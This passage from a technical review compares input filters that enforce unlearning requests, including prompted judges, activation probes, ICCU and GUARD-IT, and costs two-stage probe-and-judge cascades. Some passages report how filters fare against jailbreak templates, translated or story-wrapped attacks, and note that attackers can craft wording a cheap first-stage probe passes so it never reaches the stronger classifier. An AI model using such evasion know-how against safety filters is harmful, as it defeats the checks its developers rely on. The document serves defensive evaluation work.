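A provider receives forget requests one after another, and its filter has to enforce every request received so far. Suppose a request to forget Carmen Montenegro arrives in January and one to forget Raven Marais arrives in March. From March on, the filter must block questions about both and still pass questions about everyone else.

With a prompted filter, the developer adds Marais's name to the list in the prompt. This takes seconds, but the small Llama 2 judge described earlier lost most of its accuracy on retained authors when its list grew from two names to ten. A longer list also contains more names that other people share, so the judge may block questions about those people too.

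As forget requests accumulate, some of the labels used to train a filter become wrong. January's retain set probably included questions about Marais, and in March the developer has to relabel them as forbidden and train the classifier again. The new training data must include the questions about Montenegro, because a classifier trained only on the latest request can stop recognising earlier ones. The developer therefore has to keep examples of the material that people asked it to delete. Alternatively, it can leave January's classifier alone, train a second one for Marais, and block a query if either classifier flags it.

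### Separate filters joined by "or"

Each additional filter can block permitted queries that the others would pass. If *n* filters each have a false positive rate of *r* and make their mistakes independently, the combined rate is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*.

With *r* at 0.5 per cent, it grows as follows.

| Filters | Permitted queries blocked |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 5 | 2.5% |
| 20 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 39.4% |

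To keep the combined false-positive rate of 20 filters at 1 per cent, the developer would have to reduce each filter's rate to about 0.05 per cent. By the rule given earlier, confirming a rate that low means testing each filter on about 6,000 permitted queries without a mistake.

Real filters' mistakes aren't independent. If all 20 filters wrongly blocked the same queries, the combined rate would stay at 0.5 per cent, and if no two blocked the same permitted query, it would be 10 per cent. Filters for similar people probably overlap a lot, because a question that resembles questions about one forgotten author is likely to resemble questions about another.

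Filters that store examples instead of training on them can grow in the same way. CURaTE, the similarity filter from Bae and colleagues, needs only to add one embedding to its store for each new forget request. They claim that it preserves the model's knowledge almost perfectly over any number of updates.

This is true of the main model, whose weights never change, but users may still get fewer answers as forget requests accumulate. CURaTE decides whether to refuse a query by comparing its highest similarity to any stored entry with a threshold. Adding an entry can't lower that maximum, so if the threshold stays fixed, new requests can add refusals but can't remove any. If each stored question wrongly blocked one in 10,000 permitted queries, and these errors were independent, then 400 stored questions, as many as TOFU has for 20 authors, would block 3.9 per cent of permitted queries.

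### Refusal rules in ICCU

Pan and Wang designed ICCU for a continuing stream of forget requests. When a request arrives, an embedding model embeds its questions, and k-means clustering groups similar ones together. A language model then writes a rule for each group, prompted to make it recognise questions from that group and no others. ICCU stores each rule with the centre of its group and discards the questions. To cancel a forget request, the provider deletes its rules.

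ICCU puts each new query through up to two checks. The first, which Pan and Wang call the gate, measures the distance (one minus cosine similarity) between the query and the nearest stored centre. If the distance is above a cut-off τ, the query goes straight to the main model. Otherwise, the judge checks the query against the three nearest rules, and ICCU refuses it if any rule matches.

For each forget request, Pan and Wang find the distance within which 95 per cent of its questions lie, and they set τ to the largest of these distances. If three requests have distances of 0.30, 0.42 and 0.25, τ is 0.42 for all of them. One request with widely scattered questions therefore loosens the filter for every group, and τ can rise but not fall as requests arrive. The judge's task doesn't grow, however, because it reads three rules whether the store holds 30 or 3,000.

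### ICCU against a list of names and a linear probe

Pan and Wang compared ICCU on TOFU with a prompted filter and a linear probe, both adapted from Thaker and colleagues. They used Llama 3 8B and a 7B chat version of Llama 2, neither of which had been trained on TOFU. All the filters read the question, not the draft answer.

The prompted filter gave the model the question "Does the following question ask about any of these people", followed by the names of all 20 authors to forget, and an instruction to answer in one word. The probe, a single linear layer on the model's last hidden state, was trained on TOFU's three pairs of forget and retain sets in turn, first with 2 authors to forget and 198 to retain, then 10 and 190, then 20 and 180.

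The table gives the percentage of questions that each filter refused after all three requests.

| Filter | Forget, 2 authors | Forget, 10 | Forget, 20 | Retain, 198 authors | Retain, 190 | Retain, 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, Llama 3 | 67.5 | 49.5 | 50.7 | 17.9 | 16.7 | 14.8 |
| Probe, Llama 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 9.7 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| ICCU, Llama 3 | 97.5 | 94.0 | 92.5 | 7.5 | 3.9 | 0.6 |
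| Prompted, Llama 2 | 22.5 | 18.5 | 18.0 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Probe, Llama 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 9.7 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| ICCU, Llama 2 | 97.5 | 95.0 | 93.8 | 8.0 | 4.3 | 0.9 |

TOFU's forget sets are nested, so the 2 authors in the first set are among the 10 in the second, and those 10 are among the 20 in the third. After the third request, 18 of the 198 "retained" authors are therefore on the forget list, and a perfect filter would refuse 9.1 per cent of the questions in that column and 5.3 per cent in the next. The probe's refusal rates of 9.7 and 4.8 per cent are close to these figures and don't indicate over-filtering. Only the last column measures over-filtering alone, because nobody asked to forget any of its 180 authors.

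By that measure, the prompted filter with Llama 3 missed about half of the forbidden questions and blocked 14.8 per cent of the permitted ones, so about 72 per cent of its flags were wrong. With Llama 2, it mainly under-filtered, missing 82 per cent of the forbidden questions. These are poor results for a task that amounts to finding a name in a question. Pan and Wang didn't try a plain text search, which would probably have done better than either model.

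The table also can't show how a prompted filter's accuracy changes as its list grows. The prompt contained all 20 names throughout, so the three forget columns report results for the same filter on overlapping sets of questions. This setup fairly represents the final state, in which one filter has to enforce every request. Checking whether accuracy fell between the second name and the twentieth would also require results from shorter lists.

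Pan and Wang say that the probe benefited from overfitting, meaning that it learned its training examples too specifically. Overfitting could help because the test questions were the ones the probe had trained on. The sequence of requests also made the task easier. Each forget set contains the earlier ones, so the last round of training included every forbidden question, and the probe never had to recognize questions from an earlier request after their examples had been removed from the training data. A provider that deletes the examples after each request would make the task much harder.

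Overfitting is only part of the explanation, because the probe also did well on paraphrased questions. With 20 authors to forget, it refused 92.0 per cent of paraphrased forbidden questions and 0.2 per cent of paraphrased permitted ones, while ICCU refused 94.0 and 1.4 per cent. The probe made about 39 mistakes and ICCU about 74. On English questions, the probe was therefore at least as good as ICCU, the method Pan and Wang were promoting, unless missing a forbidden question is much worse than blocking a permitted one.

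The probe was weakest on questions in other languages. Pan and Wang machine-translated the TOFU questions into six languages. The table gives the percentage of questions refused when there were 20 authors to forget.

| Language | Probe, forget | ICCU, forget | Probe, retain | ICCU, retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 71.7 | 94.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| French | 49.2 | 93.8 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Italian | 17.0 | 93.7 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
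| Portuguese | 11.5 | 92.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Russian | 11.3 | 94.5 | 0.2 | 4.9 |
| Chinese | 6.7 | 90.7 | 0.6 | 27.7 |

Pan and Wang attribute the difference to ICCU's multilingual embedding model. If they are right, the result reflects the embeddings more than the choice between rules and probes. The probe used the hidden states of a Llama model and was trained only on English questions. A probe trained on ICCU's embeddings might have done as well as ICCU, but Pan and Wang didn't test one. ICCU itself blocked more than a quarter of the permitted questions in Chinese.

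Pan and Wang ran only the prompted filter on WMDP, because training a probe requires labelled retain examples, which WMDP lacks. This is a weak reason, since they could have taken retain examples from MMLU, which they already used to measure over-filtering. Thaker and colleagues used half of MMLU as permitted examples.

Without the probe, the only baseline for ICCU on WMDP was the old question about college exams, which had done badly with both judges. ICCU did much better, flagging 93 to 97 per cent of each subject and about 3 per cent of MMLU. But ICCU had an advantage because it built its centres and rules from the same WMDP questions it was tested on, while the exam question used none of them. The exam question's wording also stays the same however many subjects the provider adds, so its results can't show what happens as requests accumulate.

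### Which part of ICCU does the work

Pan and Wang also ran ICCU without its gate and without its rules. The table shows the percentages refused with Llama 3. The TOFU figures are for a forget set of 20 authors.

| Version | TOFU, forget | TOFU, retain | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP chemistry | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 97.2 | 14.6 | 97.8 | 98.6 | 93.9 | 27.4 |
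| Gate only | 97.3 | 0.9 | 98.8 | 98.3 | 99.3 | 5.0 |
| Both | 92.5 | 0.6 | 96.8 | 97.1 | 93.4 | 3.1 |

With only the rules, Llama 3 blocked 14.6 per cent of permitted TOFU questions, compared with 14.8 per cent when it had the list of names. The rules helped it find forbidden questions but barely reduced over-filtering. The gate, which compares embeddings and applies a cut-off, was enough by itself to bring over-filtering down almost to ICCU's low rate.

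On TOFU, adding the rules to the gate arguably made the filter worse. It refused about 11 fewer permitted questions but let about 19 more forbidden ones through. On WMDP, it refused roughly 270 fewer MMLU questions but let about 73 more hazardous questions through, which is an improvement only if answering a hazardous question is less than about four times as bad as refusing a permitted one. The trade-off would favor the rules more in a service where forbidden queries are rare.

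The gate's results may somewhat overstate its performance. By itself, the gate refused 5.0 per cent of MMLU questions, and the same rate recurs for most combinations of five embedding models and ten settings for the number of groups. A cut-off calculated only from forget questions, as the method describes, would be unlikely to give the same rate so often. Pan and Wang seem to have chosen the cut-off in these tests by measuring refusals on MMLU, which a provider with no permitted examples could not do.

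### Twenty requests in a row

When one system enforces several requests, its mistakes can overlap, as in ICCU's results on WMDP. ICCU refused 1.9 per cent of MMLU questions with rules for biology alone, 3.0 per cent with rules for cybersecurity alone and 1.3 per cent with rules for chemistry alone. Three independent filters with these rates would together refuse 6.1 per cent, but ICCU with all the rules refused only 3.1 per cent. Many of the wrongly blocked questions were presumably the same. ICCU's limit of three rules per query also helps, because a new rule can replace another instead of giving the judge one more chance to find a match.

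In a longer test, Pan and Wang split 100 TOFU authors into 20 requests of five authors each and kept the other 100 as a retain set. By the end, ICCU had 400 rules. It refused between 93 and 100 per cent of the questions covered by each request, and these rates changed by at most two percentage points as later requests arrived.

The conclusion that later requests neither overwrite nor weaken earlier ones is well supported for the forbidden questions. However, refusals of questions about retained authors rose from 2 per cent after the first request to 4 per cent after the fifth and 5 per cent after the twentieth. The final rate is more than double the original, though far below the 33 per cent that 20 independent filters would reach together if each refused 2 per cent of these questions. The retained questions were all about invented authors similar to the forgotten ones, so questions on unrelated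 subjects would probably be refused less often.

Pan and Wang did not include the list of names or the probe in this test, although it was the best opportunity to see how both perform over a long series of requests. They could have measured directly whether a judge gets worse as the list grows by using a prompt of 100 names. They also could have trained the probe on each group of five authors in turn, without the earlier examples. Twenty requests are also few for a large service, and the results do not show whether the refusal rate would level off near 5 per cent or continue to rise over thousands of requests.

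### Gated activation redirection

GUARD-IT, from Kupssinskü and colleagues, also uses a gate based on embeddings, but it alters the main model's hidden states instead of refusing. It is unrelated to GUARD, which blocks key phrases.

GUARD-IT builds its gate by embedding the forget documents with a small sentence encoder of 22 million weights and grouping them with k-means, using the number of groups that best balances closeness within groups against separation between them. It treats a query as covered if its cosine similarity to the centre of any group is at least 0.55. Kupssinskü and colleagues chose this threshold to separate the forget documents from 5,000 samples of general web text, without tuning it on the retain set.

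For each group, the program has also stored the average hidden state that the main model produces at one of its early layers. When a query is covered, GUARD-IT averages the stored states of the matching groups and removes the part that points in the same direction as the average for retained material. It scales the result to the typical length of a hidden state, which gives a direction *v*, and then changes each hidden state *h* to

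*h*′ = (*h* − α*v*) × |*h*| ÷ |*h* − α*v*|.

The constant α sets how far the subtraction turns the state away from the forgotten material, and the final scaling restores the state's original length. For example, if *h* is (3, 4), *v* is (5, 0) and α is 0.2, subtraction gives (2, 4), and scaling that back to a length of 5 gives (2.24, 4.47).

This method needs the gate to preserve the model's utility. When Kupssinskü and colleagues removed the groups and applied a single direction to every query, the utility score of a Llama model with 1 billion weights fell from 0.60 before unlearning to zero. With the gate, it stayed at 0.60.

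In a test with ten authors to forget, the gate caught 86 per cent of the forget questions and wrongly caught 1 per cent of a held-out set. The unchanged model therefore answers about one forbidden question in seven, even when nobody is trying to evade the gate. When the researchers wrapped the forget questions in jailbreak templates, the gate caught 74 per cent. The model also reveals some facts in response to questions the gate covers. Asked about the parents of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, another invented author, the 8-billion-weight model still answered correctly that his father was a florist and his mother a game developer.

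The researchers replaced the encoder with BM25, a formula search engines use to score texts by the words they share, and got about the same results. This is unsurprising on TOFU, where most questions contain an author's name. The researchers expect a stronger encoder to matter more when forbidden and permitted material share most of their vocabulary.

They also compared GUARD-IT with a version that kept the gate but instructed the model to refuse covered queries. They report that this left the forgotten answers largely recoverable. With ten authors to forget, the overlap between the model's answers and the recorded ones was 0.72, compared with 0.56 for GUARD-IT. A model that refused most of the covered questions would have had a much lower overlap, so the small model probably ignored the instruction. A program that returned a fixed refusal whenever the gate caught a query would have been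 a stronger baseline, at least for users who see only the text.

To test accumulating requests, Kupssinskü and colleagues split the questions about the ten TOFU authors into ten equal parts and unlearned them one after another. After each round, GUARD-IT regrouped all the forget documents received so far. The table gives a combined score for forgetting and remaining ability on the 1-billion-weight model, where higher is better. SatImp is a fine-tuning method that reweights the training loss.

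| Method | Round 6 | Round 8 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD-IT | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| SatImp | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| A variant of RMU | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

GUARD-IT's score stayed at 0.61 on the 3-billion-weight model. Across both model sizes, the scores of eight of the sixteen fine-tuning runs had fallen to zero by the tenth round, so repeated fine-tuning is risky, although some methods still scored fairly well.

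GUARD-IT's constant score is weak evidence of how it would handle requests on new subjects. The researchers tested every round on the questions from all ten parts, including parts not yet requested, and GUARD-IT did as well after six rounds as after ten. They explain that the parts share topics, so the program finds the same groups in six parts as in ten. If each part covers a different author, the gate was already suppressing answers about people nobody had yet asked it to forget, which is over-filtering. If the parts mix questions about the same authors, the last four rounds added few new people. The researchers also report only the model's overall scores for each round, not the gate's error rates.

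To form the groups again, the provider must also keep the forget documents, or at least their embeddings and hidden states. Kupssinskü and colleagues acknowledge that this data needs protection because it derives from the material to be forgotten. ICCU writes its rules once, so it doesn't need to keep this data.

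## Running cost, and combining the two kinds of filter

An input filter has to process every query, and nearly all queries are permitted, so most of its running cost comes from queries it lets through.

### What each filter adds to a query

A language model processes a token by multiplying each of its weights by a number and adding up the results, which takes about two arithmetic operations per weight. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* uses this rule of thumb to estimate how much computation filters need. The table applies it to a query of 100 tokens and a main model with 70 billion weights.

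| Filter | Operations per query | Share of the main model's cost of reading the query |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the main model's activations | 1.6 million | 0.00001% |
| Separate encoder with 125 million weights | 25 billion | 0.2% |
| Prompted judge with 8 billion weights | 1.6 trillion | 11% |
| Prompted judge with 70 billion weights | 14 trillion | 100% |

Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text, including its hidden states. The probe in the first row scores every token and has one weight for each of the 8,192 numbers in a hidden state. The encoder is the same size as the RoBERTa model that *REDaCT* uses.

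The figures for the judges leave out their instructions. If these are 200 tokens long, the judge processes 300 tokens per query and costs three times as much. A provider can avoid most of the added cost by storing the model's calculations for the fixed part of the prompt and reusing them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an Anthropic paper on blocking jailbreaks, assumes this in its cost estimates, so in those estimates a prompt with 32 solved examples costs no more per query than one with none. The calculations for a list of forgotten names could also be reused, because the list is the same for every query. ICCU would benefit less, because it gives the judge a different selection of rules each time.

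A one-word verdict adds almost no computation, but a judge that first generates 200 tokens of reasoning has to process those too. It also takes longer because it generates them one at a time.

Users notice how long a filter delays the answer, not how many operations it performs. A separate filter can run at the same time as the main model, and then it adds delay only if it takes longer than the main model takes to produce its first word. The testing firm Artificial Analysis compared guard models in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* (2026), in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of them. The firm timed each model on 450 prompts and counted errors on 7,232. Some models caught more unsafe prompts but also blocked more safe ones, and the firm concludes that no single model suits every product. The timings are only a rough guide to a busy service, because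 the firm sent one prompt at a time. The firm also timed OpenAI's moderation service over the internet but ran the other models on its own machines.

### Access to the activations

A probe needs little extra compute because it uses hidden states that the main model already computes to answer. Only someone who runs the model can read those states. A company building on another firm's hosted model usually gets back only text, so it has to use a prompted judge or a separate encoder.

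A linear classifier takes a lot of compute if it needs a separate large model to supply the embeddings. On TOFU, Thaker and colleagues' linear classifier used a separate Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, so each check took about as much compute as a prompted judge of that size. The classifier would add almost no compute only if it used the hidden states of the model that answers the questions.

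A probe also can't block a query until the main model has started processing it, whereas a separate filter can block it beforehand and save that computation. The saving is small when forbidden queries are rare.

### Changing the rule

A developer can change what a prompted filter blocks by editing a sentence in its prompt and repeating the tests, whereas changing a trained filter requires new labels and retraining.

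Computing time is usually the smaller part of that cost. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, training a probe took up to two hours on one A100 graphics card, once the researchers had stored the activations. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights took about two hours on a faster card. Computing for the whole project cost about $7,000, including failed experiments.

Labels need more care, but a small correction may not require many of them. The researchers trained a probe on synthetic conversations, then gave it 32 labelled examples of the kind of conversation it would have to classify. This improved its ranking of new examples. However, the rule for classifying conversations hadn't changed, so the result doesn't show that 32 examples are enough to teach a probe a new forbidden subject.

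Some trained filters can also follow an edited rule. Artificial Analysis tested guard models, including gpt-oss-safeguard and Granite Guardian, that take a written policy with each request. Anthropic instead uses a language model to generate training examples from a written list of permitted and restricted content. A developer can edit the list and generate new examples, but still has to retrain the classifier.

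### How well cheap filters work

The best measurements of filters that use little compute come from work on detecting misuse or high-stakes conversations, not from unlearning. The compute figures should also apply to unlearning, because they depend on model size and query length, but the error rates may not.

A main model's hidden states probably represent danger, since its developers trained it to refuse dangerous requests, but that training wouldn't teach it to represent whether a novelist is on a provider's deletion list. An unlearning filter may also have to block harmless questions about a dangerous subject, which a misuse filter should pass. These studies trained their probes on thousands of examples, and a deletion request may supply only 40.

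Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic compared probes with dedicated classifiers in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They trained every filter on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. The harmful test prompts were about 4,000 disguised versions of dangerous questions and 2,500 prompts from people who had attacked an earlier system. They measured the share of harmful prompts each filter caught at false positive rates between 0.1 and 10 per cent.

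The best of their low-compute probes scores each token and keeps a running score, which is the average of the new token's score and the previous running score. The filter uses the highest running score. A single token with a score of 1 among zeros raises the running score only to 0.5, but three in a row raise it to 0.875, so a short dangerous passage counts for more than a stray word. This probe performed about as well as a dedicated classifier 2 per cent the size of the main model. A probe that averaged the whole prompt did worse than the smallest classifier tested, which was 0.6 per cent the size of the main model.

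They also retrained a copy of the main model's final layer to output a verdict, reusing all the earlier layers' calculations. This copy slightly outperformed a classifier a quarter of the main model's size, and retraining up to 16 layers brought no clear further gain. The exact costs are confidential, but the researchers give illustrative figures of 0.1 per cent of the main model's cost for the probe and 4.25 per cent for the retrained layer. The retrained layer costs more mainly because the main model must process an added question about whether the prompt is harmful.

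None of the attackers had targeted these filters directly, so the ranking could change if they did.

The study of high-stakes interactions is less favourable to probes. Its probe used activations from one layer of Llama 3.3 70B to detect conversations that could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. The researchers trained it on conversations written by GPT-4o and tested it on six other datasets. Its AUROC was comparable to that of fine-tuned models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. But when the false-positive rate was limited to 1 per cent, the probe caught only 43 per cent of high-stakes conversations, and the best language-model monitor caught 55 per cent. Either would miss too much to be the only filter for a hazardous subject.

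The researchers found some of the probe's errors by testing it on hand-written examples. It flagged a harmless story about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but not when they removed the word "emergency". It also gave a lower score to a request for ways to harass people when a request for a Barcelona itinerary came first. An unlearning probe could similarly flag a harmless prompt because it contains the surname of an author the model is meant to forget, or miss a forbidden question at the end of a long harmless one.

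### Spending more on hard queries

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, keep the filter inside the main model but let it do more work when it is uncertain. Their classifier starts with a linear probe and can add up to four more terms. With *z* as the query's average hidden state, the term of order *k* is

λ₁(*u*₁ · *z*)^*k* + λ₂(*u*₂ · *z*)^*k* + … + λ₆₄(*u*₆₄ · *z*)^*k*.

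Training sets the numbers λ and the lists of weights *u* separately for each order. The second-order term can respond to pairs of numbers in the hidden state that are informative only together, the third-order term to groups of three, and so on. The researchers train one term at a time and keep the earlier terms fixed, so the classifier can stop after any term.

The classifier stops computing terms as soon as its score is below a limit τ or above 1 − τ. Suppose τ is 0.2 and the linear probe's total is −0.6. The score is then 0.35, which is between 0.2 and 0.8, so the classifier computes the second-order term. If that term is −1.2, the total falls to −1.8 and the score to 0.14, so the classifier stops and the query passes.

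They tested this on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts with 86,800 training examples and 1,700 test examples. The table gives the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), as a percentage.

| Main model | Linear probe | With all five orders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.0 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.7 | 88.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.2 | 84.5 |

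The linear probes scored between 95 and 98 per cent on validation data taken from the training set, but about 10 to 12 points lower on the test set. The extra terms recovered only a small part of that loss. Stopping early gave nearly the same results as computing every term, but it saves little computation, because the four extra terms for Gemma 3 27B have about 1.4 million weights in total, compared with 27 billion in the main model. A provider could compute all four for every query.

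Oldfield and colleagues also expect that the method may need stronger safeguards against overfitting when training data is scarce, as it often is in unlearning.

### When real inputs differ from the training data

In January 2026, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google published *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a study of probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of their probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all short, and tested them on several kinds of input that differed from the training data. The long test prompts hid a request among large amounts of code. The table gives error rates in per cent.

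| Filter | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Ordinary long prompts blocked | Harmless security questions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 70.5 | 0.5 | 11.4 |
| Linear probe, running score | 11.4 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 13.6 | 16.8 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 10.1 |
| Attention probe, highest of short windows | 8.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 6.7 |
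| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 0.7 | 14.1 |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11.4 | 55.4 | 10.6 | 0.2 | 25.5 |

The averaging probe did reasonably well on short attacks but missed almost every long one, because the surrounding code outweighed the request in the average. The running score, which had worked well at Anthropic, fixed this but blocked more than an eighth of ordinary long prompts. A harmless prompt with hundreds of thousands of tokens has many chances to produce a high score.

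The Google researchers chose the probe in the fourth row for further experiments. It takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. Training an ordinary attention probe directly on long prompts gave a similar overall error but took 22 times as much compute.

The chosen probe did worse than the prompted model on some kinds of attack. It missed 26 per cent of attacks spread over several messages, compared with 14 per cent for Flash. When another model rewrote attacks as stories, the probe missed 42 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for Flash.

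The last column of the table most closely resembles over-filtering in unlearning, because it covers permitted questions on a neighbouring subject, such as how a past data breach happened. The chosen probe blocked about half as many of these as Flash did. But the probes' rates partly depend on Google's priorities. Kramár and colleagues gave errors on ordinary prompts 25 times the weight of errors on harmless security questions when choosing thresholds. A provider whose users are security professionals would need different weights.

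### A probe followed by a judge

A two-stage filter screens every query with a classifier that needs little compute and sends only the suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. Suppose a probe escalates 98 per cent of forbidden queries and 5 per cent of permitted ones to a prompted judge. The judge then blocks 95 per cent of the forbidden queries it receives and 10 per cent of the permitted ones.

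| | Forbidden queries | Permitted queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probe reads | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Judge reads | 980 | 5,000 |
| Judge blocks | 931 | 500 |

The whole filter catches 0.98 × 0.95, or 93.1 per cent, of forbidden queries and wrongly blocks 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5 per cent, of permitted ones, whereas the probe alone would wrongly block 5 per cent. The judge reads about 6 per cent of all queries, so the 8-billion-weight judge from the cost table would add about 0.7 per cent to the computation the main model uses for reading, instead of 11 per cent.

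The filter misses 69 forbidden queries. The judge wrongly passes 49 of them, which a better judge could catch. The probe never escalates the other 20, so even with a perfect judge the filter would catch only 98 per cent of forbidden queries. To catch some of those 20, the developer has to lower the probe's threshold. If the probe then escalated 99.5 per cent of forbidden queries and 15 per cent of permitted ones, the judge would have to process nearly 2.7 times as many queries to catch about 14 more forbidden ones.

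Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that attackers can exploit this weakness. They only have to find wording that the probe classifies as safe, and the query never reaches the stronger classifier.

The developer must also measure the judge's error rates on the queries that the probe escalates. The permitted queries among them are the ones that most resemble forbidden queries, so the judge will probably make more mistakes on them than on ordinary traffic. ICCU also combines a gate with a judge, and its results suggest that the 10 per cent error rate in the example may be optimistic. Adding the Llama 3 judge to the gate lowered refusals on MMLU only from 5.0 to 3.1 per cent, so the judge confirmed about 62 per cent of the gate's mistakes. At that rate, the filter in the example would wrongly block 3.1 per cent of permitted queries instead of 0.5 per cent.

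Anthropic's misuse filter does much better in this respect. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-stage filter on a month of real traffic without affecting users. The first stage, a probe, escalated about 5.5 per cent of the traffic, and the complete filter would have refused 0.05 per cent, or fewer than one in a hundred of the escalated queries. These figures don't measure how many harmful queries the filter missed. The second stage was a classifier trained for the task, which may explain part of the difference from ICCU's small prompted judge.

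The same paper shows why the first stage should use as little compute as possible. In an earlier version, the first stage was a small language model that used about a third as much compute per query as the second stage and passed on about 10 per cent of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit per query, the average was 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, 77 per cent of it from the first stage. A probe that uses almost no extra compute and escalates 5.5 per cent of traffic reduces the average to about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of the earlier figure. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the complete filter adds about 1 per cent to the compute needed to run the main model, compared with 23.7 per cent for the company's first system.

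A probe can improve accuracy as well as save money if it and the judge make different mistakes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that, on jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Their filter therefore combines the two scores for escalated queries, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45.

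The study of high-stakes interactions also averages the scores, but it sends the monitor the queries whose probe scores are closest to the median. When a fine-tuned 8-billion-weight Llama model scored only the 40 per cent of queries nearest the median, the pair did as well as that model alone did on all the queries. This rule suits the study's test sets, in which half of the conversations were high-stakes. In a service with one forbidden query in a thousand, the median query is clearly permitted, so the rule would send the judge mostly the wrong queries.

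Google's system uses two thresholds. The filter passes a query if the probe's score is below the lower one, blocks it if the score is above the upper one, and sends only the queries in between to a prompted Gemini model. This saves calls to Gemini, but Gemini can't correct the probe's false alarms that score above the upper threshold.

In Google's tests, the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash together had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues also report a setting in which the probe passes 8 per cent of queries to Flash. If all queries cost the same, that would be about a twelfth of the cost of Flash alone, so the two figures probably describe different settings. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.
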